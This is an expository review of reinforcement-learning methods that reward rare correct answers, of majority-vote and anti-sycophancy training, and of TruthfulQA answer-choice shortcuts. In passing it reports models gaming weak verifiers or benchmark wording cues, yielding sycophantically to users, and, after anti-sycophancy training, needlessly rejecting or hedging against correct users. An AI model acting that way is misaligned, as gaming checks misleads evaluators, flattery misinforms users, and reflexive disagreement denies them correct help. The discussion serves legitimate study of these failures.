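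When each question has only one correct answer, the pass rate equals the correct answer's propensity, so the two kinds of weighting are the same. In the running example, the hard questions are those that the outsider won. A model that names the outsider 10% of the time has a pass rate of 10% on those questions and 90% on the others, and the log objective weights them by 10 and 1.11. As before, training leads the model to name the outsider 30% of the time, with an accuracy of 58%. This loss of accuracy need not occur in mathematics, where a better model can work out which answer is right. It remains wherever the evidence leaves real doubt, because the model then learns to guess in proportion to its beliefs.

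## Bonuses for unusual correct proofs and solutions

In the running example, the answer itself looks unlikely. In mathematics and programming, many different proofs or programs can reach the same correct result, and it is usually the method that is unlikely. A verifier checks each attempt, so a developer can favour unusual methods without rewarding wrong ones.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, tried this on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A proof earns 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, an open model with moderate proving ability, and trained it on 9,600 theorems. An earlier search, which used a great deal of compute, had shown that nearly all of these were solvable. They used each theorem once, sampling 32 proofs from the model, and tested the model on another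 200 theorems.

### GRPO's neglect of rare proofs

Ordinary GRPO raised the share of test theorems the model solved within 1 to 16 attempts, but with hundreds of attempts, the trained model solved fewer than the untrained one.

Improvement at large numbers of attempts has to come from making rare correct proofs more likely. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more likely. If the model already solves a theorem half the time, its pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but its pass@512 was already practically 100%. If it solves a theorem on average once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly moves, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

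GRPO mostly fails to make unlikely correct proofs more probable. For the first 800 training theorems, He and colleagues ranked each group of 32 proofs by their probability under the untrained model. They then checked how often training had raised the probability of the correct proofs at each rank. Training did so more often for correct proofs that were already probable, and almost never for the least probable ones. They call this rank bias. It also appeared in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and a small neural network, so it is not specific to Lean or to language models.

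This bias isn't built into GRPO's formula, which stops pushing up an answer's probability once it has risen by a fixed percentage. A rare answer needs very little extra probability to reach that limit, so He et al. attribute the bias to the optimizer, the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the model's parameters.

### The unlikeliness reward

Their remedy is the unlikeliness reward. For a group of G samples, it is

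reward = correctness × [1 − β × (G − rank)/G],

where the most probable sample has rank 0 and the least probable has rank G − 1. He and colleagues set β to 0.25. In a group of 32, the most probable proof earns 0.75 if it is correct, the least probable earns about 0.99 if it is correct, and every wrong proof earns 0. Despite its name, the method adds nothing to the reward for a rare proof. It takes up to a quarter of the reward away from common ones.

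Suppose 8 of the 32 proofs are correct and are spread evenly over the ranks. Under ordinary GRPO, each correct proof has an advantage of 1.73. With the unlikeliness reward, the advantage ranges from about 1.40 for the most probable correct proof to about 2.04 for the least probable, a ratio of about 1.5. Dividing fully by an answer's probability can make this ratio many times larger.

He and colleagues skip any group in which all the proofs are correct or all are wrong, and say that correctness therefore still decides whether each sample becomes more or less likely. That isn't quite true when nearly every proof succeeds. If 30 of 32 are correct, the average reward is about 0.82, so a correct proof that earns 0.75 is below average and becomes less likely. This may help. In the best training run, the number of different proofs fell at first and later recovered, and He and colleagues suggest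 that penalising the dominant proofs let rarer ones reappear.

In the running example, this reward would distort the model's choice only a little. Even if the outsider always earned 0.99 when correct and the favourite only 0.75, naming the outsider would have the higher expected reward once its chance of being correct exceeded 43%, compared with 50% under equal rewards. A model that gives the outsider a 30% chance should still name the favourite.

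### More theorems, slightly worse first attempts

As a second remedy, He et al. made more than one optimization pass over each batch of samples, where GRPO normally makes only one. With more passes, common correct proofs are the first to reach the limit on how much their probability can increase, so the later passes mainly affect the rare ones. The table shows how many training theorems each method solved with its 32 attempts.

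| Training method | Optimization passes | Theorems solved, of 9,600 | Gain over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7,707 | – |
| GRPO | 1 | 7,860 | 153 |
| GRPO, stronger KL penalty | 2 | 8,008 | 301 |
| GRPO, stronger KL penalty | 3 | 8,006 | 299 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger KL penalty | 1 | 8,023 | 316 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger KL penalty | 2 | **8,065** | **358** |

The model attempted each theorem before training on it, so these counts measure generalization. But the lower four rows also use five times plain GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model. In a control run with only the stronger penalty, performance with many attempts per theorem stopped deteriorating but did not improve much on the original model, so the penalty alone does not explain the gains.

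The second pass helps nearly as much as the unlikeliness reward, and using both proves only 57 more theorems than two passes alone. But a second pass makes every training step about 37% longer, since writing and checking a batch of proofs takes about 120 seconds and each pass takes about 70. The unlikeliness reward needs almost no extra computation. Four passes made training unstable.

On the test theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially improved pass@k at large k and slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the model He and colleagues trained with their best method performed about as well as DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained version. On their own test set, pass@128 was 88.8% for their model, 87.5% for DeepSeek's and 83.1% for the untrained one. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark, DeepSeek's model scored highest at 51.2%, compared with 50.6% for theirs and 49.2%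 for the untrained one.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* argues that the unlikeliness reward targets only diversity, which can harm correctness. Its method favours rarer correct answers and applies a separate adjustment to wrong answers to improve accuracy.

### Rare strategies instead of rare texts

The unlikeliness reward depends on the probability of a proof's exact text. A proof with odd variable names can rank as unlikely even if its idea is standard. Long proofs also tend to rank as unlikely, because each additional token lowers the proof's probability.

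In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward unusual strategies instead. In their example, two solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 that apply the quadratic formula in different words share a strategy, while one that factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) uses a different one. For each training problem, the model writes eight solutions, and a larger model from the same family groups them by approach, with instructions to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct. The developer then multiplies each solution's GRPO advantage by 1/f^α, where f is the number of solutions in its group and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect.

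Suppose six of the eight solutions use the formula, five correctly and one with an arithmetic error. The seventh factors the equation correctly, and the eighth tries an unusual method that fails. The table gives the advantages for α = 1.

| Solution | Ordinary GRPO | Uniqueness-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, correct | +0.58 | +0.10 |
| Factoring, correct | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Formula, wrong | −1.73 | −0.29 |
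| Unusual method, wrong | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The weight applies to errors as well as successes, so a rare strategy receives a larger reward when it succeeds and a larger penalty when it fails than a common one. The same symmetry made crowd-based weights safe in the running example. However, it also removes most of the penalty for a common mistake.

Hu and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics, physics and medicine. They summarised each pass@k curve by its average height, which the table shows for Qwen2.5-7B. The two mathematics tests are AIME, an American competition, and the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

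| Test | Untrained, k up to 64 | GRPO, k up to 64 | Uniqueness-aware, k up to 64 | Untrained, k up to 256 | GRPO, k up to 256 | Uniqueness-aware, k up to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.131 | 0.116 | **0.160** | 0.302 | 0.273 | **0.335** |
| HLE mathematics | 0.112 | 0.112 | **0.138** | **0.291** | 0.273 | **0.291** |
| Physics | 0.212 | 0.228 | **0.236** | 0.322 | 0.304 | **0.347** |
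| Medicine | 0.555 | 0.560 | **0.564** | 0.682 | 0.686 | **0.690** |

The new method's gains over GRPO are largest in mathematics and tiny in medicine. At the larger budget, GRPO does worse than no training on three of the four tests, and the new method only matches no training on HLE. Hu and colleagues report that pass@1 did not get worse.

The researchers also checked by hand whether the trained model used more of the methods that people use. On 16 of 20 hard AIME problems, the trained and untrained models covered the same number of human methods in 32 attempts, and on the other four the trained model covered more. On one geometry problem, it found all five known approaches, while the untrained model found two. The comparison didn't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so some of the improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general.

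The method depends on the grouping, which Hu and colleagues admit can be wrong. If the judge had put the factoring solution in the same group as the formula, its advantage would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.08. If the judge had mistaken one formula solution with strange notation for a new strategy, that solution's advantage would have been five times that of each correct solution left in the formula group, and the model would have learned to vary its notation. But the weight is always positive, so bad grouping can't turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward.

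A weak verifier is a greater danger. Lean checks every step, but verifiers for competition problems usually check only the final number. A solution that reaches the right number through a strange and invalid argument looks like a rare correct strategy and gets full credit.

### Rarity without correctness

Both of these methods give a positive reward only to correct solutions. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rarity bonus without this condition. It groups the samples for a question by the reward they earned and scores each sample as one divided by the number of samples in its group. If seven of eight samples are correct, each correct one scores 1/7 and the wrong one scores 1. The score therefore measures how rare an outcome is, not whether the answer or the strategy is unusual.

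Wang and colleagues then standardise these scores as GRPO does. If the only outcomes are right and wrong, the advantages are exactly those of ordinary GRPO when correct answers are in the minority. When correct answers are in the majority, the advantages are the same size but have the opposite sign, so training favours errors. With four correct and four wrong answers, every advantage is zero. A model trained only on this bonus would drift towards getting half of its answers wrong.

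Wang and colleagues apply the rarity bonus only to a small extra network, the rollout head, which shifts the main model's word probabilities while it generates training samples. This is meant to produce more of the mixed groups of right and wrong answers that GRPO can learn from. In alternating stages, the main model trains on those samples with an ordinary reward for correctness and formatting. The developer discards the rollout head before deployment, so the model that users see has never received the bonus.

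The bonus turned out to be unnecessary. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 80.7% with GRPO, 83.2% with a rollout head trained on rarity, and 83.6% with a rollout head trained on the ordinary reward. The last two scores differ by about five of 1,319 questions, which is too few to show that the rarity bonus does harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the two roles.

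### The dispute over low-probability tokens

Researchers also disagree about the rarity of single tokens. A rare token need not lead to a rare answer, but a model can't change its line of reasoning without at some point producing an unlikely token.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that training eliminates valuable rare tokens. Words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" often open a new line of reasoning, but they also appear in many wrong answers. GRPO penalises every token of a wrong answer, so the model gradually stops using these words where its predictions are uncertain, which is where they are most useful.

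Rewarding randomness in general does not solve the problem, because it also encourages irrelevant words. On five mathematics tests, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% with GRPO alone and 50.4% with an added entropy bonus. Huang and colleagues instead protect a token only if it is among the rarest 1% or so in the batch, belongs to an answer with a negative advantage, and is at least 2% as probable as the most likely token at that point. With all three conditions, the average rose to 60.2%. Without the last, which filters out noise, training collapsed. In the 2026 conference version, Huang and colleagues report relative improvements of 3% to 8% across a wider range of models and subjects.

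Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite danger in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. They prove that the size of a token's update is roughly proportional to one minus its probability, so a token with a probability of 1% gets an update about ten times as large as one with a probability of 90%. When they updated only tokens with probabilities below 25%, the probabilities of high-probability tokens changed more than when they updated those tokens themselves. Of the tokens with probabilities above 75% that GRPO was supposed to make more likely, slightly fewer than half became more likely.

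Their simplest remedy gives rare tokens less weight. It raised average accuracy on mathematics tests from 39.0% to 40.0% with one training set and from 39.8% to 41.1% with another. The gains on logic puzzles were much larger, especially on the harder ones.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues reduce the weight of rare tokens in both right and wrong answers, which also softens the penalties that worry Huang and colleagues. They disagree about rare tokens in correct answers, which Yang and colleagues give less credit and Huang and colleagues leave unchanged.

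Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, take a middle position on those tokens. A correct answer can contain a miscalculation that the model later fixes, and GRPO rewards the mistake along with the rest of the answer. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to mark errors in a small model's successful answers and found that such mistakes persisted throughout the first 50 updates. Their method reduces the credit for a rare token only where the model strongly favored another. A token with a probability of 1% loses credit if another word had a probability of 97%, but not if a hundred words were about equally likely. The credit never falls to zero, so a useful but unlikely token can still build up credit over many successful answers.

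On eight mathematics and science tests, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 40.6% with GRPO, 41.7% with Yang and colleagues' reweighting and 43.8% with this method. This suggests that judging a token's rarity against the model's own uncertainty works better than treating all rare tokens alike. The comparison did not include Huang and colleagues' method, which acts on wrong answers and could in principle be combined with this one.

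### When only one attempt has to succeed

A failed Lean proof wastes only the computing time needed to write and check it, because Lean rejects it and nobody relies on it. A single accepted proof settles the theorem, so a model's reckless attempts do little harm and may succeed.

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) weights each question in the training objective by k(1 − p)^(k−1), the rate at which pass@k rises with p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With k = 16 attempts, the weight is about 14 for a question the model solves 1% of the time, 3.3 at 10% and only 0.0005 at 50%. Questions the model already gets right half the time have almost no effect on training, because 16 attempts will nearly always include a success.

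They applied a version of this weighting to supervised fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Training for 64 attempts raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. The standard errors are around two percentage points, so the loss at pass@1 is less certain than the gain at pass@64. A protein-design experiment showed the tradeoff more clearly. When the model had to match a target property, training for the best of two samples lowered the average single-sample score from 7.26 to 5.36 but raised the expected best of 32 from 8.89 to 9.96.

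In the running example, suppose a model makes ten independent attempts and a perfect verifier picks out any correct one. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model should name the outsider, and what happens if a user instead takes one answer from the same model without checking it.

| Outsider's chance | Best share for ten checked attempts | Chance that one of ten is correct | Accuracy of one unchecked answer | Accuracy of always naming the likelier answer |
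|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 99.9% | 55% | 90% |
| 30% | 48% | 99.9% | 51% | 70% |
| 60% | 51% | 99.9% | 50% | 60% |

With ten checked attempts, the model should name the outsider nearly half the time, even if it agrees with the consensus that the outsider has only a 10% chance. Its belief hardly matters because the verifier chooses among the attempts. For a user who takes one unchecked answer, the same policy is reckless contrarianism, because it is wrong 45% of the time on questions where copying the consensus would be wrong 10% of the time.

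This loss at pass@1 arises because the two answers contradict each other, so each attempt that gives one leaves fewer for the other. Different correct proofs of one theorem do not conflict, so a model can divide its attempts among them and still succeed every time. A user who sees only one of the proofs loses nothing. A bonus that only redistributes probability among correct solutions can therefore, in principle, avoid the loss.

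Lochab and colleagues come close to this in practice with a method that aims for an even split among correct solutions. On five mathematics tests, it raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO for three models, while pass@1 was about the same. The equations in its correct solutions were also more varied, so the improvement did not come only from different wording.

Other methods do lower the quality of the first answer. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) varied the weight of a diversity bonus from 0.25 to 2. With Team-GRPO, a modified algorithm, the average distance between responses rose from 0.17 to 0.25, while the score of the first response fell from 9.09 to 8.51. With ordinary GRPO, the larger bonus reduced the average distance from 0.19 to 0.15. A developer who adds such a bonus therefore needs to measure both the variety of responses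 and the quality of a single answer, especially if users will see only one.

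## Training on questions where the majority is wrong

A developer who wants a model to find correct answers that most others miss can keep the 1-or-0 reward and train more often on questions where the majority is wrong. But because the majority is then usually wrong in the training data, the model may learn to dissent regardless of the evidence.

### How selection changes the best answer

In the earlier example, the outsider wins 10 of 100 questions, and the better-informed model gives it a 30% chance on 25 of the 100 and about 3% on the other 75. Always naming the favourite gets 90 right. Training only on the 10 questions that the outsider won rewards always naming the outsider, which gets 10 of the 100 right. Judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes rewards extreme forecasts in much the same way.

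Adding back some of the questions that the favourite won limits the damage. Suppose the developer keeps every outsider win and a share k of the favourite's wins. If the outsider's real chance is b, the model does best in training by naming the outsider when b > k(1 − b), or b > k/(1 + k). Adding back 5 of the favourite's 90 wins makes k equal to 1/18 and the threshold about 5%, compared with 50% when all 90 are kept. The model then names the outsider on the 25 questions where the outsider has a 30% chance, and gets 80 of the original 100 right on average.

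The lower threshold changes the model's answer only when the model gives the outsider a chance between 5% and 50%. If the model can check the candidate answers well enough that this chance is always 1% or 99%, it gives the same answer under either threshold. Selecting questions this way is therefore much safer in mathematics, where such checks are often possible, than in forecasting.

### A model that reads eight attempts

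Majority voting, a common way to use several attempts at a problem, picks the most frequent final answer. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model called AggLM to do better. AggLM reads eight solutions and writes its own. They told it that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct, and instructed it to fix mistakes and combine useful ideas. They trained it with GRPO and the 1-or-0 reward.

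AggLM started as a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers divided each problem's solutions into 16 sets of eight. They called a set hard if its most frequent answer was wrong and easy otherwise. They kept every hard set and varied the number of easy ones. The table shows accuracy on two years of AIME and two years of HMMT, another mathematics competition.

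| Training data | Majority wrong in training | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard sets only | 100% | 64.2% | 46.1% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| 5 easy per 100 hard | 95% | 68.9% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 31.9% |
| 10 easy per 100 hard | 91% | 69.9% | 49.6% | **33.7%** | **32.3%** |
| 20 easy per 100 hard | 83% | 69.7% | 49.1% | **33.7%** | 31.2% |
| 50 easy per 100 hard | 67% | **70.7%** | **50.0%** | 33.3% | 32.1% |
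| All sets (270 easy per 100 hard) | 27% | 66.2% | 46.7% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| No training | – | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Majority voting | – | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |

Trained on one easy set for every two hard ones, AggLM beat majority voting by about 3 points on AIME24 and by 4 to 5 points on the other tests. The model trained only on hard sets did worse than voting on AIME24 and HMMT24, about the same on AIME25 and better on HMMT25. It scored within two points of the untrained model on every test. Training on all the data gave results close to majority voting, as one would expect from a model that mostly follows the majority.

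### What the flat middle suggests

Reducing the easy sets from 50 to 5 per 100 hard ones raises the odds that the majority is wrong in training from 2:1 to 20:1. None of AggLM's four scores varied by more than two points across these mixtures, and a single problem is worth 3.3 points because each test has only 30. This suggests that the model learned to judge the solutions themselves. If it had based its dissent on how often the majority was wrong in training, the tenfold change in odds should have altered many of its answers.

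Tests with a stronger model's solutions support this reading. When Qwen3-8B wrote the eight solutions, majority voting scored 81.6% on AIME24 and AggLM scored 82.4%. A model that dissented out of habit would have lost many of the answers that voting got right. On HMMT24, where voting scored only 44.6%, AggLM scored 53.0%. Zhao and colleagues also found that AggLM gained most over voting when few of the eight solutions shared the most common answer, and did about as well as voting when most of them agreed.

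The weak result from hard sets alone has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to distrust the majority, since these sets never penalise rejecting it, or, as Zhao and colleagues mention, rewards may have become too sparse. A set with a wrong majority often contains no correct solution. On AIME24, at least one of the eight solutions was correct 76.5% of the time, and the most frequent answer was correct 67.9% of the time, so only about 27% of the sets with a wrong majority contained a correct answer. The same calculation gives between 11% and 29% on the other tests. When a set contains no correct answer, the model has to solve the problem itself, and if all its attempts fail, GRPO gives it no learning signal.

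The pattern of losses is some evidence that sparse rewards caused them. If the cause were habitual distrust of the majority, the losses should be largest where the majority is usually right. Compared with training on 50 easy sets per 100 hard ones, training on hard sets alone lowered the score by 6.5 points on AIME24, where voting got 68% right. But it lowered the score nearly as much on HMMT24, by 5.5 points, where voting got only 29% right. On the other hand, adding just 5 easy sets per 100 hard ones recovered about two-thirds or more of the loss on every test, which seems a lot for so few extra rewards. Counting how often each version rejected a correct majority would help settle the question, but Zhao and colleagues don't report this.

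Even when AggLM picks the right minority answer, its argument can be wrong. In one problem, the task is to count the amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents for which always taking the largest coin that fits uses the fewest possible coins. The coins are worth 1, 10 and 25 cents. Only one of the eight solutions gave the correct answer, 610, and AggLM chose it. But AggLM wrongly said the rule fails because a remainder such as 17 cents can be made from fewer 10-cent and 1-cent coins. The rule actually fails when giving up a 25-cent coin reduces the total, as when three 10-cent coins replace one 25-cent coin and five 1-cent coins. The reward depends only on the final number, so it would reinforce the wrong explanation too.

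Developers can also weight questions smoothly instead of keeping or dropping them. Ousherovitch and Tewari derive a weighting for majority voting similar to their pass@k weighting in the previous section. It gives the most weight to questions where a small improvement is most likely to change the vote's outcome. If the correct answer needs five of nine votes, the weight is 630p⁴(1 − p)⁴, where p is the chance that one attempt is correct. This is about 2.5 when p is 50%, 1.2 when it is 30% and 0.04 when it is 10%.

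A question gets the same weight whether the model answers it correctly 10% or 90% of the time. In the two-answer example, if the model names the outsider 10% of the time, the questions the outsider won get the same weight as those the favorite won, so the weighting doesn't encourage unjustified dissent. But it does little to help the model find rare correct answers. In supervised training on mathematics problems, a version of this method raised the accuracy of a 16-vote majority from 23.6% to 25.9%, with standard errors of about two points.

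### Benchmarks built from popular errors

TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, uses a similar selection for all 817 of its questions, so a model could do well on it by rejecting whatever most people believe.

In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, showed that simple rules could find most of the correct choices without the question. On the 256 questions Turner analysed, each with one correct option, random guessing would get 22.4% right. If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct one. For example, the options for what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Eliminating such options and guessing among the rest gets about 49% right, and always choosing the odd one out gets 73%.

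Combining the two rules could in theory score 79.6%, although Turner later noted that this may be slightly too high. In practice, a program that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the rules scored 66.6% without showing the model the questions. GPT-4, which did see the questions, scored 60% at its release.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a two-choice version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Each question now has one correct answer and one wrong answer that expresses the popular error, and the two are similar in length and format where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, where the extra options could no longer help, so they argue that models had mostly not exploited the old flaw. This is weak evidence, since random guessing also scores higher, at 50%, when there are only two choices.

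The answer choices in the new version still contain strong clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the answer choices from half the questions, without the questions. It then chose correctly on 83% of the other half.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, identified some of the clues. They trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and how many negations and hedges it contains. The classifier was right 68.9% of the time without access to the questions. Negation was the most useful clue, since 25% of the true answers open with one, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is because the questions were chosen to target popular errors, and the true reply to a popular error is often "No".

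Training on such data can teach a model to treat denials as true. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA answers, each using a different language model's internal representation of the text. They tested the classifiers on 131 new question pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and extra length usually found in true answers. Five of the nine scored below 50%. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B was right 26.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% on questions with naturally written answers.

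Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that contributed most to these clues, leaving 476 of 790. The six-feature classifier scored only 52.2% on the cleaned set. Training on this set raised the Llama-based classifier's score on the reversed pairs to 45.0%, and four other classifiers also improved significantly. But the cleaning balances only the wording. The questions still concern popular errors, so a model that distrusts popular beliefs has an advantage. Removing that advantage would require adding questions where the popular belief is true.

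### Needless disagreement after anti-sycophancy training

Training against sycophancy can involve the same kind of selection if the training data include only users who are wrong. The data in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* also include users who are right.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reject users who are right. It used 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, and had the user suggest the correct answer while admitting to being unsure. The table compares how often models accepted this suggestion with how often they answered correctly when a user's question contained an error. SMART, the paper's method, searches for good lines of reasoning and rewards each step for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer.

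| Method | Correct despite user's error, Mistral | Correct despite user's error, Qwen2.5 | Accepts correct hint, Mistral | Accepts correct hint, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 9.3% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 23.8% | 21.6% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 31.4% | 37.0% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | **42.6%** | **50.3%** | **64.8%** | **79.6%** |

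Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning made the models better at resisting errors than the prompt did, but the fine-tuned models also rejected most correct hints. SMART did better on both measures, so a model can resist false claims without distrusting users in general.

Training a model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence can also avoid the damage that Ma and colleagues found after training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure. After joint training, it abandoned correct answers on the fact-checking dataset 26.4 points less often than before training and used evidence slightly more often. But every model they tested had at least one dataset, out of four, on which joint training failed to improve both behaviours. Qwen3-8B had three, and it had less to gain because it already yielded to pressure less than the others.

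Changing a model's internal signals can have a similar side effect. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) had users assert both sides of each topic, for example that the Earth is flat and that it is round. Adjusting these signals in Llama-3-8B to reduce sycophancy sharply reduced its agreement with contradictory opinions on matters of taste, but also reduced its agreement with true statements by 20%. A test with only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

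Current commercial models show the same connection between resisting users and resisting evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) suggested answers that conflicted with the model's own. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Neither pattern is ideal, because Opus 5 gave little extra weight to better sources and Sonnet 5 accepted almost anything from them. Prompts that warned only against deferring to the user also made models less willing to follow trustworthy sources.

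Excessive caution can also appear as hedging. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), telling models not to be sycophantic reduced how often they switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points, but it sometimes made them uncertain about answers they had previously got right. A lower sycophancy rate therefore isn't enough to show that a model has improved. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, but that figure doesn't show whether the newer model also disagrees more with users who are right.

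### Counting rightful and wrongful changes together

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple way to combine the two kinds of change. Suppose a model is right a share a of the time before a user objects. It then abandons a share k of its correct answers and repairs a share c of its wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak,

so the objection helps only if a is less than c/(c + k). With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and repaired 43.2% of its wrong ones. It had started with 66.0% accuracy, so it gained 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens it repaired just 12.3% and lost 1.3 points, so a test that cuts replies short can make reconsidering look harmful.

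Counting both abandoned correct answers and repaired wrong ones also shows when an intervention only makes a model stubborn. Lee adjusted the same model's internal signals until it stopped abandoning correct answers, which it had done 6.1% of the time in that test. Its rate of repairing wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy did not change. Counting only abandoned answers would have made the intervention look like a complete success.

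The same formula applies to a model that reviews a majority's answer. If the majority is right 90% of the time, the model is more accurate than the majority only if it overturns wrong majorities at more than nine times the rate at which it overturns right ones. A model that overturns half of the wrong majorities and 5% of the right ones gains 5 correct answers per 100 questions and loses 4.5. If it overturns 10% of the right ones instead, it loses 9 and would do better to copy the majority.

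However, changing to the correct answer doesn't always show good judgment. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts changes in both directions after a user's rebuttal, but the rebuttals contain invented support even when they argue for the correct answer. A model that changes its answer may simply be easy to persuade. Shapira and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a change by the evidence the model had at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless claim can be true.

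*BASIL* (2025) applies this standard to probabilities. It compares a model's stated belief with the one that Bayes' rule implies, so it can detect whether the model updated too much or too little. When models had updated too little, pressure from a user usually moved them closer to the correct probability by accident. In the running example, the evidence might justify raising the outsider's probability from 10% to 30%, while the model raises it only to 15%. A user's insistence could then push the model to the correct 30% without giving it any new evidence.

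## Scoring answers when no answer key exists

A dissenting answer can be well supported long before anyone can confirm it, and some questions in history or philosophy never get an official answer. To train a model on such questions, a developer has to base the reward on other answers, much as Levy used market prices as the target for forecasts. This makes dissenting answers hard to reward, because most of the other answers contradict them.

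### Rewarding the majority answer

The simplest substitute for an answer key is a vote among the model's own samples. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without showing it the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of those solutions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

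Suppose a model gives one answer in 90% of its samples and another in 10%, and each sample is rewarded for matching the majority vote. The common answer wins almost every vote, so the rare answer is almost never rewarded, even when it is correct, and the rewards favour always giving the common one. If the rare answer is right on 30% of such questions, switching to the common answer every time raises accuracy from 66% to 70%. If the rare answer is right on 60% of them, the same switch lowers accuracy from 42% to 40%. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the model cannot learn from them which case it is in.

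*Co-RL* (2026) proves that, for a single question with two possible answers, majority rewards push the correct answer's probability toward zero if the model gives that answer less than half the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that the probability of the model's most common answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

The method has produced large gains in mathematics. The table shows accuracy before and after training for three of the models Zuo and colleagues tested. AMC is another American mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

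| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Gains were smaller where the model had less prior knowledge. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

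After training, a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the model had learned more than to repeat that vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute much of this to "lucky hits", where the vote is wrong but a different wrong answer still correctly earns no reward. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the correct answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those that a real answer key would have given. Suppose 10 of 64 samples share one wrong answer, 3 are correct and the other 51 are wrong in many different ways. The vote rewards the 10 and gives the other 54 nothing, which is the right reward for the 51 wrong answers, so about 80% of the rewards are right. Reward accuracy can therefore be high even when no correct answer is rewarded. With only two possible answers, there are no lucky hits, and a wrong vote makes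 every reward wrong.

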